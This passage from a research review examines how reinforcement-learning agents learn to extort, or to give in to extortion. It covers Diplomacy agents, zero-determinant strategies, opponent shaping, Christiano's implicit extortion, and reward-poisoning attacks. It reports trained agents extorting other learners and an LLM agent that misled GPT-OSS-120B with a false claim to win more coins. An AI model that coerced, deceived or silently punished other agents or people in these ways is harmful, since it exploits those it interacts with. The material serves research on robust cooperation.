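The next approach was to penalise an agent throughout training for departing from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate players in about 46,000 online games. They then trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play, with each player maximising

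expected reward − λ × (distance from the imitation network's choices).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A large λ keeps a player close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue reward more freely. Once the search on a given turn has settled, the probability of choosing an order *a* is proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

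where τ(*a*) is how often the imitation network would choose the order and *Q*(*a*) is its estimated reward.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. If the two orders are worth the same, the agent keeps the human 90-to-10 split at any nonzero λ. This is useful for conventions, since reward alone can't determine which of several equally good arrangements to use.

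During training, Diplodocus gives players different values of λ, so some stay closer to human play than others. In actual games, it models its opponents as varying in the same way but uses a small λ for its own moves. It therefore picks moves that should do well against roughly human play.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The researchers also entered a retrained DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play a best response to the network that imitates humans. They also tested all four agents against a population of other AI agents.

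| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular participants | Average score with other AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

Each agent played only 50 games with people, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or show a clear difference between it and BRBot. DORA's 13% is close to the average of 14.3%, so it played about as well as the average participant.

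BRBot is the agent most like one that has learned to refuse scripted extortionists, because it also trained against opponents with fixed behaviour. It did fairly well in games with people, but in games with other AI agents it scored about 10 points below Diplodocus, with standard errors of only 1 point. The researchers think Diplodocus did better partly because it was less closely fitted to the imitation network's mistakes.

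Training on human games may simply have prepared Diplodocus for the conventions of the new people it faced in the tournament. Those games came from webdiplomacy.net, and the researchers recruited players from the same website and from Diplomacy mailing lists. The human-started agent from 2021 had also learned how people play, but it scored only 3.2% against six DORAs.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

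More recent work also favours agents that stay close to human play. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy using targets that combine estimated reward with human habits. In a mixed population of AI agents, it scored 23.0%. Cicero, an earlier agent trained with human games and a similar search method, scored 20.8%, while DORA scored 5.7%. An agent that started from human play but wasn't kept close to it during training scored 6.6%. DipNet, which only imitates people, scored 1.8%, so imitation alone isn't enough. The training methods may not explain all of these differences, because the agents differed greatly in size and all played without their usual search. No people took part in the games.

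Self-play also produced unsuitable habits in a driving simulation, where agents don't compete for territory as they do in Diplomacy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained one set of agents by self-play alone and another by self-play with a penalty for departing from 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Both sets reached their destinations safely in about 97% of runs when they drove among copies of themselves. Among replayed human drivers, the first set caused collisions in 2.1% of runs and the second in 0.7%. The replayed drivers came from the same dataset as the human examples. They also couldn't react to the agents, so the experiment tested how well the agents fit in with traffic but not how they would fare among drivers who could punish bad driving.

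Self-play without human data still works well in two-player games of pure conflict. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that used it to reach the top of the public one-on-one rankings in an online strategy game. Self-play works in these games because sound methods find a strategy that limits an agent's average losses against any opponent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that when players' interests are only partly opposed, no procedure is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Even if training reaches one, an unfamiliar player may be following a different one.

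Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 tournament with newer no-press agents. Other recent research on Diplomacy includes negotiation by message. One example is the system for testing language models described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026).

### Yielding and punishing

The Diplomacy experiments' closest evidence on threats comes from three expert players, who reviewed anonymised games from the 2022 tournament. One thought DORA failed to allow for "vindictiveness". As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Each expert based these impressions on only 7 games per agent. They disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another very weak, but all three thought DORA played badly.

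One possible explanation is that DORA trained only with copies of itself, which chose orders for their expected reward, so it probably had little experience of players who retaliate out of anger. An agent that learns to refuse threats could have the same problem. If it trains only with adaptive extortionists, it may learn that threats are always empty. An agent trained only with extortionists committed to carrying out their threats may give in to bluffs.

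Agents may therefore also rely on conventions to decide when to yield and when to punish, and these may be harder to reconcile when the agents' interests conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studies bargaining problems in which agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit them both. One agent might demand what it considers its fair share and punish refusal, while the other refuses because it considers the demand extortion. The paper suggests training agents that can follow different norms in different circumstances, and finds that this improves their results. But an extortionist could exploit this flexibility by pretending to follow whichever norm would make the other agent give in.

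None of these Diplomacy experiments isolated threats, so they can't show that DORA had learned a faulty rule about when to yield. Its low scores could come entirely from support orders that didn't match its allies' moves. It is also hard to tell which moves are threats, because an army on the border counts as a threat here only if its owner wouldn't otherwise want to attack, and in Diplomacy the owner often would.

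*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied punishment more directly. Its agents could negotiate contracts about joint plans, and those that broke their contracts gained an advantage over those that kept them. This advantage was much smaller when the other agents were inclined to punish contract-breakers. This is evidence that punishment can deter misconduct among Diplomacy agents, but the punished agents had broken a contract rather than refused a demand.

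Penalising an agent for departing from human behaviour might help it predict which people will carry out their threats. But if the people in the data often gave in to threats, the penalty would also push the agent towards giving in. The data would offer little guidance on threats those people had never faced, or on extortionists that don't behave like people.

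## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: varied opponents can teach an agent to give in

In Diplomacy, it is hard to tell which moves are threats, or what a player would have gained by ignoring them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to calculate exactly what a target gains by giving in. It is also the game in which training against many different opponents most clearly taught an agent to give in.

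In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But when the same two players meet many times, each can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds.

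### A strategy that extorts

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered "zero-determinant" strategies, which let one player fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, and a player who uses an extortionate strategy makes an average gain above 1 point that is always a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain above 1 point.

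In their main example, the multiple is 3. The extortionist looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with the probability in the second column:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortionist cooperates | Change from its previous move | (Its payoff − 1) − 3 × (target's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortionist cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
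| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players have just cooperated, for example, the extortionist's chance of cooperating goes from 1 in that round to 22/26 in the next, a change of −4/26. Each number in the third column is the number in the last column divided by 26. Over a long game, the extortionist's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the third column average out to zero. The last column must then also average zero, and so

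extortionist's average − 1 = 3 × (target's average − 1).

The target's behaviour affects how much both players earn above 1, but not the ratio.

Suppose that the target always cooperates. Only the first and third rows of the table then occur. The extortionist switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back again with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. The average scores are

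extortionist: 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73;

target: 3 × 7/11 + 0 × 4/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91.

The extortionist earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the target earns much less.

### Why the target still does best by cooperating

The target can earn at most 1.91 against this strategy. If it always defects, the extortionist soon does the same and both earn 1. If the target cooperates at random half the time, it earns about 1.52.

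Defecting only now and then doesn't help the target either. A cooperating target earns 3 more points in a round when the extortionist cooperates than when it defects, and the extortionist's chance of cooperating in the next round is also higher by 15/26. Counting later rounds, the target gains 3/(1 − 15/26), or about 7.1 points, each time the extortionist cooperates. If the target defects while the extortionist is cooperating, it gains 2 points at once but loses about 2.5 later, because the extortionist's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 11/13 to 1/2. If it defects while the extortionist is defecting, it gains 1 point and loses about 1.9.

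The target can end up conceding without understanding any of this. Press and Dyson simulated a target that kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its own score, against an extortionist with a multiple of 5. In all ten runs they show, the target reached full cooperation, which gave the extortionist 3.94 and the target 1.59. They saw the same result in many other runs but have no proof that it always happens. Reinforcement learning also moves an agent step by step towards higher reward, so we should expect it to teach an agent to cooperate fully with an extortionist too.

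Refusing makes sense only if the extortionist might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes an unfair split and the other accepts or rejects it. A target that rejects the split hurts both players in the hope of a better split. If the extortionist has left a fixed strategy running, refusing lowers the target's own score and cannot win it a better split.

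Suppose adaptive extortionists switch to fair cooperation when the target refuses. If we ignore the rounds before the switch, a refuser earns 3 per round from adaptive extortionists and 1 from committed ones. A conceder earns 1.91 from both. Refusing is then better on average if fewer than 6 in 11 extortionists are committed. If we count the rounds before the switch, refusing an adaptive extortionist in a 100-round game earns more than conceding only if it switches within about 54 rounds.

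A zero-determinant strategy may not make a threat at all. The target gets 1.09 less per round than under mutual cooperation but 0.91 more than under mutual defection, so the extortionist looks more like a seller who charges a high price. Punishing also doesn't lower the extortionist's payoff in the round in which it punishes, because defecting always earns more than cooperating in a single round. The model is therefore more useful for understanding the pressure to accept bad terms than for understanding threats to do harm that would also hurt the threatener.

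People don't always accept such terms. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which people cooperated half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones. The extortionate strategies beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous strategies did. The 2015 paper instead reports that extortionate strategies earned more than generous ones. It suggests that people in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn, in which case more practice would have made them give in more.

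### Agents that learn to extort

Agents can discover extortion without being given the formula. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of agent to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A naive learner updates its behaviour after each batch of games as if the other player's behaviour were fixed. A learning-aware agent is rewarded for its total score over a series of games, while its opponent keeps learning between them. It can therefore discover that its behaviour now affects what the opponent will do later. Researchers call this influence opponent shaping.

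In the game Meulemans and colleagues used, each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula fitted the learned strategies closely but not exactly.

The researchers then let agents that had learned to extort train against each other, and these agents ended up cooperating. Two fixed extortion strategies would do badly together. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), a discussion of Press and Dyson's result, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that if each strategy guarantees its player twice what the other gets, both players get nothing. Agents that keep learning can avoid this outcome. An extortion strategy gives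 its opponent a higher payoff for cooperating more, so each agent has a reason to cooperate more, and neither keeps its advantage.

Extortion also fails to last in models of evolution. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that selection replaces extortionate strategies with generous ones. A generous strategy accepts the lower of the two scores when the players fall short of full cooperation.

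In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups with both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups with only learning-aware agents kept defecting. The researchers also examined an older method called LOLA, in which an agent calculates how its opponent will learn over the coming steps. Agents that looked only a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead kept trying to extort each other and earned little.

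Giving in to a learning-aware agent could still be better than the alternatives. In one simple game, players harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning, but the naive agents earned more on average than they did with opponents trained by other methods, partly because the two players attacked each other less. The target in Press and Dyson's example is in a similar position, since it earns less than its fair share but more than it would get from mutual defection.

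### Training against random strategies

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, simplified this approach by leaving out the separate naive learners. They expected an agent that adapts to its opponent during a game to be open to extortion in the same way. Such an agent learns in context, meaning its network stays the same during the game but its choices depend on everything that has happened so far.

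Each game lasted 100 rounds and had the same payoffs as in Meulemans and colleagues' work. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

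Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, each with 10 random seeds. One was a standard reinforcement learning method called A2C. The other was their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement, which works in a cycle:

1. A network learns to predict the moves and rewards in recorded games.
2. During play, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher reward.
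3. The program adds the new games to the record and retrains the network.

With both methods, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then repeated the training, changing one feature at a time. First, they removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only against another learner. Then they restored the mixture but told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing. For a fixed strategy, the agent received the strategy's exact probabilities, and for another learner it received a marker. In both cases, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other.

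So varied opponents weren't enough to produce cooperation. The agents also had to work out from the play what sort of opponent they faced. An agent given labels for its opponents could presumably learn one way to treat fixed strategies and another for learners, without learning to adapt during a game.

### From adapting to being extorted

To see why the mixture worked, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against random fixed strategies alone and tested it on several specific ones. During each game, the agent worked out how its opponent behaved and switched to the best response.

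They then froze this agent and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game but no longer changed from one game to the next. The new agent learned to extort it, using rewards and punishments during the game to get it to cooperate on unfair terms.

Finally, they trained two of these extortionists against each other. At first, each made the other more cooperative within a single game. As training went on, both agents came to play more cooperatively as a matter of course. In the full mixture, all of this can happen together, because the fixed strategies keep the agents adapting while the other learners try to exploit that adaptation.

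The results with A2C were less clear. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round from its frozen target. Mutual cooperation would have paid 1, and a zero-determinant strategy with a multiple of 3 would earn about 1.29 from a full cooperator in this version of the game. The agent trained with Predictive Policy Improvement earned about 0.9, which was the larger share of a total that extortion had reduced. But the A2C agent's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it had learned a complicated attack on that particular target. It may have exploited a flaw in one network, as the agent trained to beat DORA in two-player Diplomacy did, rather than the target's general tendency to adapt. The pairs of A2C extortionists also began to cooperate, but with some of the five seeds they fell back into mutual defection.

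### What generalised was the best response

Training against varied opponents is the usual way to prevent overfitting, and in one sense it worked here. The frozen agent could work out what an unfamiliar opponent rewarded and do it, rather than rely on memorised replies to particular opponents. This general skill led it to give in to the new extortionist, because conceding is the best response to an opponent that rewards concessions and won't change its terms whatever the agent does.

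Weis and colleagues found that agents trained against the mixture of opponents often defected once they had identified an opponent with a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate. With these payoffs, a player loses 1 point in the current round by cooperating and gains 2 when the opponent cooperates. Cooperating therefore raises a player's total score only if it makes the opponent sufficiently more likely to cooperate later. An opponent that always cooperates gets nothing in return, so other players have a reason to cooperate only in exchange for concessions, which they then get.

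The frozen agent had probably met something close to extortion in training. About 1 in 1,250 random strategies has all four later-round probabilities within 0.1 of those in a typical extortion strategy with a multiple of 3. An agent that plays hundreds of thousands of training games will meet hundreds of these. Each time, it earns more by giving in, because a fixed strategy never lowers its demands.

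The main reason not to read the experiment as a failed attempt to teach refusal is that the agents had nothing to gain by refusing the fixed opponents. Every opponent in that half was committed (*p* was 1 in the earlier arithmetic), so refusing a demand couldn't change what it did. The agents also earned nothing for discouraging later extortion, since they aimed to maximise their reward within each game. They may have had some reason to hold out against other learners, which could adapt during a game, but Weis and colleagues didn't measure this separately.

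A developer who wanted an agent to refuse could also train it against extortionists that give up. The agent might then learn to refuse at first and concede only if the extortionist persists. This would be a good response to a mixture of adaptive and committed extortionists, but it would probably fail the frozen-agent test. A new extortionist that plays the agent thousands of times can learn how long the agent refuses and persist slightly longer. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep refusing in some games where conceding would earn it more, and training that counts only the reward from the current game discourages this.

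The choice of fixed opponents matters too. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the conditions they tried. They warn that much earlier research relied on a small and somewhat arbitrary choice of opponents, so its conclusions may not generalise. Weis and colleagues used a program to draw their fixed strategies instead of choosing them by hand, but all of these strategies remember only one round, so drawing more of them would never produce one that gives up after ten refusals.

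Being open to extortion may also have a benefit. The agents trained in the full mixture ended up earning close to 1 per round with each other. The agents trained without fixed strategies, or with labels, may have been harder to extort, but they ended up earning close to 0. It seems each learner had to respond to pressure before the other could persuade it to cooperate. An agent that ignored all pressure might miss this benefit, which would be a form of false refusal.

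But the benefit depended on both sides being equally able to learn and retaliate. Weis and colleagues trained a new extortionist only against the agent that had been trained solely on fixed strategies. They don't report running the same test on agents trained on the full mixture. Cooperation between two of those agents doesn't show that either could resist an extortionist trained to exploit it. The researchers say these agents still adapt to their opponents, which is what made the first agent vulnerable.

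### Training an agent to reciprocate

An agent that reciprocates doesn't play the best response to a fixed extortionist. The simplest reciprocating strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over a long game, it gives both players equal average scores per round. With Press and Dyson's original payoffs, an extortionist with a multiple of 3 ensures that its score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its target's score does. Both conditions can hold only if each player averages exactly 1 per round.

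| Opponent's strategy | Against a target that always cooperates | Against a tit-for-tat target |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion with a multiple of 3 | Opponent 3.73, target 1.91 | 1 each |
| Tit for tat | 3 each | 3 each |

The tit-for-tat target loses 0.91 per round by not giving in to the extortionist. But an opponent that can learn earns 3 against this target by playing fairly and only 1 by extorting. Against the target that always cooperates, it would earn more by extorting.

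In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models to reciprocate in this way, using three games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with its usual names removed. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each knows how much the other values them. In the third, Trust-and-Split, the players exchange messages before dividing coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Their combined payoff is highest if they reveal their hands honestly and give the coins to whoever values them more.

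Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three games. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions with a positive advantage for the agent. Leaving out the discounting over time, Advantage Alignment instead uses

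own advantage now + β × (own advantages so far) × (other player's advantage now),

where β sets the size of the extra term. If the game has been going well for the agent, this term strengthens actions that help the other player. If it has been going badly, the term strengthens actions that hurt the other player. During training, the method needs to know both players' rewards, but the finished agent doesn't. The agent trains against copies of itself and against a store of its earlier versions.

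The researchers applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, with eight seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with cooperators, and against an opponent that always defected they lost little beyond the first round. The other two games gave these average scores per round against greedy opponents, with the agent's score first:

| Agent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
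|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost almost nothing by not being greedy. They also did much better than greedy agents when they played with copies of themselves, averaging 109.8 in Split No-Comm and 41.6 in Trust-and-Split. But they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7 in Split No-Comm.

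In these experiments, a wider range of opponents helped only when the training rule also favoured reciprocity, and then in just one game. When the researchers set β to zero but kept the earlier versions as opponents, every run they tried ended in greedy play, in all three games. When they kept the extra term and removed the earlier versions, the score in Split No-Comm fell from about 111 to 83, close to the greedy level, but the other two scores changed little.

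### Testing with a new extortionist

Piche and colleagues also used the frozen-agent test. They first trained a new agent by ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, run at a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the new agent began to exploit the larger model. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

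The researchers then trained new agents against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents couldn't gain an advantage over the frozen ones and learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence than a test against fixed greedy opponents, because the new agents could look for any behaviour that increased their reward. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the frozen agent played the best response and the new agent learned to extort it. But the two experiments used different games and very different models, so they don't prove that reciprocity caused the different results.

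The Advantage Alignment agents trained only with themselves and their earlier versions, so they had never met the fixed cooperators and defectors, the separately trained greedy agents or the new learners. But greedy behaviour may not have been new to them, since similar models drift towards it during training. The learned opponents also came from the same base model. Piche and colleagues didn't keep any type of threat out of training, and they offer no guarantee against the worst possible opponent. None of the fixed opponents used a zero-determinant strategy.

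The training wasn't fully reliable either. Two of the eight seeds settled into greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, ended up producing malformed text. Agents could in principle send explicit threats in Trust-and-Split, but the new learners used a single training method and got only one attempt per seed to discover that threats worked. An extortionist that had already learned to threaten other agents would be a harder opponent.

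## Extortion without a stated threat

The extortionists in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never stated a threat. They only changed their moves, and their targets learned which responses earned more reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that something similar, which he called implicit extortion, could happen to almost any agent that learns from reward. An outsider wants the agent to do something, such as make a payment or leak information. Whenever the agent fails to do it, the outsider does some damage without explanation, even though this also leaves the outsider worse off. The agent learns to avoid the actions that are followed by losses. Summarising the argument in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, Shah (2018) points out that the target may not know this is happening.

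When an outsider doesn't even hint at a threat, the agent has only its record of actions and rewards to go on. In Christiano's most blatant example, the outsider asks for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day when the money doesn't arrive. A person would immediately recognise this as extortion, but a reward-trained agent may learn only that it does better on the days when it pays.

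The learning method matters little. An agent that plans using a learned model of which events follow which would learn that attacks follow non-payment, so it would plan to pay.

### What the extortionist earns

An agent that has learned to pay will still sometimes not pay, because it has to try other actions to keep learning. Its exploration rate, ε, is the share of the time it tries them. In Christiano's example, ε is 0.1, which he considers high for important decisions. Each payment is $100, and each punishment costs the target $150 and the extortionist $500.

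In ten demands, the agent pays nine times and the extortionist punishes it once. The extortionist collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. The agent goes on paying, because losing $100 is better than losing $150.

Two ratios determine whether this is profitable:

- Payment efficiency, *a*, is the extortionist's gain from a payment divided by the target's cost. In the example it is 100/100, or 1.
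- Destructive efficiency, *b*, is the target's loss from a punishment divided by the extortionist's cost. In the example it is 150/500, or 0.3.

Christiano's condition for profit is *a* × *b* > ε. To derive it, suppose that complying costs the target *c*, so the extortionist gains *ac*. Punishment must cost the target at least *c*, or refusing would be cheaper than paying. Inflicting a loss of *c* costs the extortionist *c*/*b*. Its average profit per demand is therefore at most

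(1 − ε)*ac* − ε*c*/*b*,

which is positive when *ab* > ε/(1 − ε). For small ε, the right-hand side is close to ε, so Christiano's condition is a good approximation. With ε at 0.1, the exact threshold is 0.11, and the example's 0.3 is well above it.

The example's punishment is harsher than necessary, so the real margin is thinner. The extortionist breaks even if the agent withholds payment one time in six. But the extortionist could save money by punishing only 70% of refusals. The agent would still lose $105 on average by refusing, and the irregular pattern would be harder to spot.

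A more cautious agent is more profitable to extort. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the extortionist's average profit per demand rises from $40 to $94, because it hardly ever has to punish the agent.

### Before the agent has learned to pay

The calculation above applies only once the agent pays reliably. If it pays one time in ten, ten demands bring in $100, and punishing the nine refusals costs the extortionist $4,500. Punishing might still be worth it in the long run, but it is a large investment with an uncertain return.

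Christiano gets around this by having the extortionist start with rewards, returning $20 whenever the agent sends $10. Once the agent sends money often, the extortionist gradually returns less and starts to punish non-payment. The table follows this outline, but the figures for the later stages and for how often the agent pays are illustrative. Each dollar of damage costs the extortionist a dollar.

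| Stage | Agent pays | Money returned | Loss for not paying | Agent's advantage from paying | Extortionist's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 10% of the time | $20 | $0 | $10 | −$1 |
| Both | 50% | $12 | $8 | $10 | −$5 |
| Punishment only | 95% | $0 | $20 | $10 | +$8.50 |

Paying leaves the agent $10 better off than refusing at every stage, so its training pushes it towards paying just as strongly throughout. An extortionist that started with punishment alone would lose $17 per demand while the agent paid only 10% of the time.

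In the experiment closest to Christiano's argument, a program learned this sequence without being given it. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), two simple learners played the prisoner's dilemma while a third agent, the planner, watched. After each round, the planner could raise or lower either player's reward by up to 3 points. Its objective was to increase the players' combined payoff, minus a small penalty for intervening, and it calculated how each intervention would change the players' next update.

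At first, the planner rewarded cooperation. Once the players cooperated most of the time, punishing the rare defections took less intervention, and the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation. The total it had to hand out per round fell towards zero. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 98.7%, compared with 0.004% without a planner.

Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. Mutual cooperation fell to 0.48% in the prisoner's dilemma but stayed at 99.6% in Stag Hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Extortion is more like the prisoner's dilemma, because the target would be better off not paying if nobody punished it. The extortionist therefore has to stay and punish the occasional refusal. If it leaves, an agent that is still learning should eventually stop paying.

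This planner's goal was good for the players, who earned about 3 points each instead of 1. But the players responded only to their total reward, so a planner built to benefit itself could presumably have taught them to hand over protection money. The planner tested here also had unusual advantages, since it could change rewards directly and calculate its effects exactly. When it had to estimate those effects from samples of play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3%, and its average intervention rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points per round.

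### Outsiders with less control

Later experiments gave the outsider fewer of these advantages. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to influence a learner through play alone. Like Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents, it earned reward for its total over many games, with the learner updating in between. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, over 100 updates, it discovered zero-determinant extortion without being told how its opponent learned. It could see the opponent's exact strategy in this small game, but in a larger one it had only the record of past play. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the method scored higher against every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma tests than mutual cooperation would have.

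These results bear on an early objection to Christiano's argument. Extorting a learner in this way requires planning over many of its updates, and reinforcement learning might not be able to teach an agent to look that far ahead, so it was unclear who would do the extorting. Christiano answered that people could, as could AI systems trained to imitate people. Lu and colleagues have since shown that reinforcement learning can also produce such an extortionist if its training covers enough of the target's updates.

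*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested the same idea with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each move was a single letter, so neither player could state a threat. The learner updated after every 20-round game, and the shaping agent after every five games. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point per round. The shaping agent instead steered the learner into exploitable play, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in two other competitive games.

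An extortionist of this kind can't rely on punishment alone. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid, and each can hurt the other by taking coins of the other's colour. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that the shaping agent still cooperated about 25% of the time in one situation where it could have withheld cooperation altogether. The paper suggests that without this occasional reward, the other player would probably have learned to always defect.

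How much the outsider can achieve depends on how much control it has over the agent's reward. With direct control, it can achieve nearly everything. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), a learner repeatedly chose between two options, usually taking the one that had paid better so far. An attacker who altered the payoffs got it to choose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. Against another type of learner, which favours options it is still unsure about, the attacker made much of its total change to the payoffs near the beginning, as in Christiano's account of the early phase.

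An outsider that can only change its own behaviour may fail to force a victim's choice. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The victim earns 1 for matching another agent's choice of A or B, 0 for a mismatch and *r* for doing nothing. An attacker controls the other agent and wants the victim to do nothing. Its best strategy is to choose A and B equally often, which makes either guess worth 0.5 on average, so the attack works only if *r* is above 0.5. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack exists is, in general, computationally intractable (NP-hard). In their simulations, forcing a behaviour also became harder as the attacker's influence over the other agent fell.

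So an agent's best protection may be that few outsiders can do it enough damage to extort it, a protection that doesn't depend on having learned to refuse.

### Why practice with worded threats does not help

Even if training taught an agent to refuse whenever someone makes harm conditional on non-compliance, the agent would have no stated threat to refuse in a case of implicit extortion. No single message contains the condition, so the agent could discover it only by comparing what happened after many different actions. It might therefore pay an extorter $100 a day even though it refuses every threat that is put into words.

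An agent learns to give in to extortion through the same updates that teach it everything else. A delivery agent learns from falling reward that customers dislike late parcels. If a saboteur slashes its tyres whenever it uses a certain road, it learns to avoid that road in the same way. Training on threats stated in words changes how the agent responds to certain messages, but doesn't change this learning process. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, later updates could even weaken its trained refusal.

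Reward training won't easily correct this mistake either. Giving in attracts more extortion, but Christiano argues that this harm appears after the agent has been updated, so the training can't link it to the decision to give in. The same problem arose with worded threats when training rounds ended before any extortionist gave up. It is worse here because the agent refuses only in isolated experiments. If the extortionist would quit after ten refusals in a row, an agent that refuses at random one time in ten will produce such a run in about one of every ten billion sequences of ten demands.

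The argument depends on the agent continuing to learn. Many developers fix an agent's network before release. An outsider can't then retrain the network but may still exploit an agent that adapts within an episode. If the developer later trains a new version on records of the agent's work, though, those records will include the punishments. Mohammadi and colleagues note that an attacker can corrupt such data by behaving in a chosen way while the developer collects it.

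No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to refuse worded threats and then punished it silently. A reader of Christiano's argument proposed a simpler test, but nobody seems to have run that either. One agent can take 100 points from both players, and the other can give the first agent 100 points by giving up 10 of its own. Payment efficiency would be 10 and destructive efficiency 1, so extortion would be profitable even if the target withheld payment nearly half the time. Such a lopsided game would show whether the effect occurs, but little about how often extortion is profitable in practice.

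### Telling punishment from ordinary feedback

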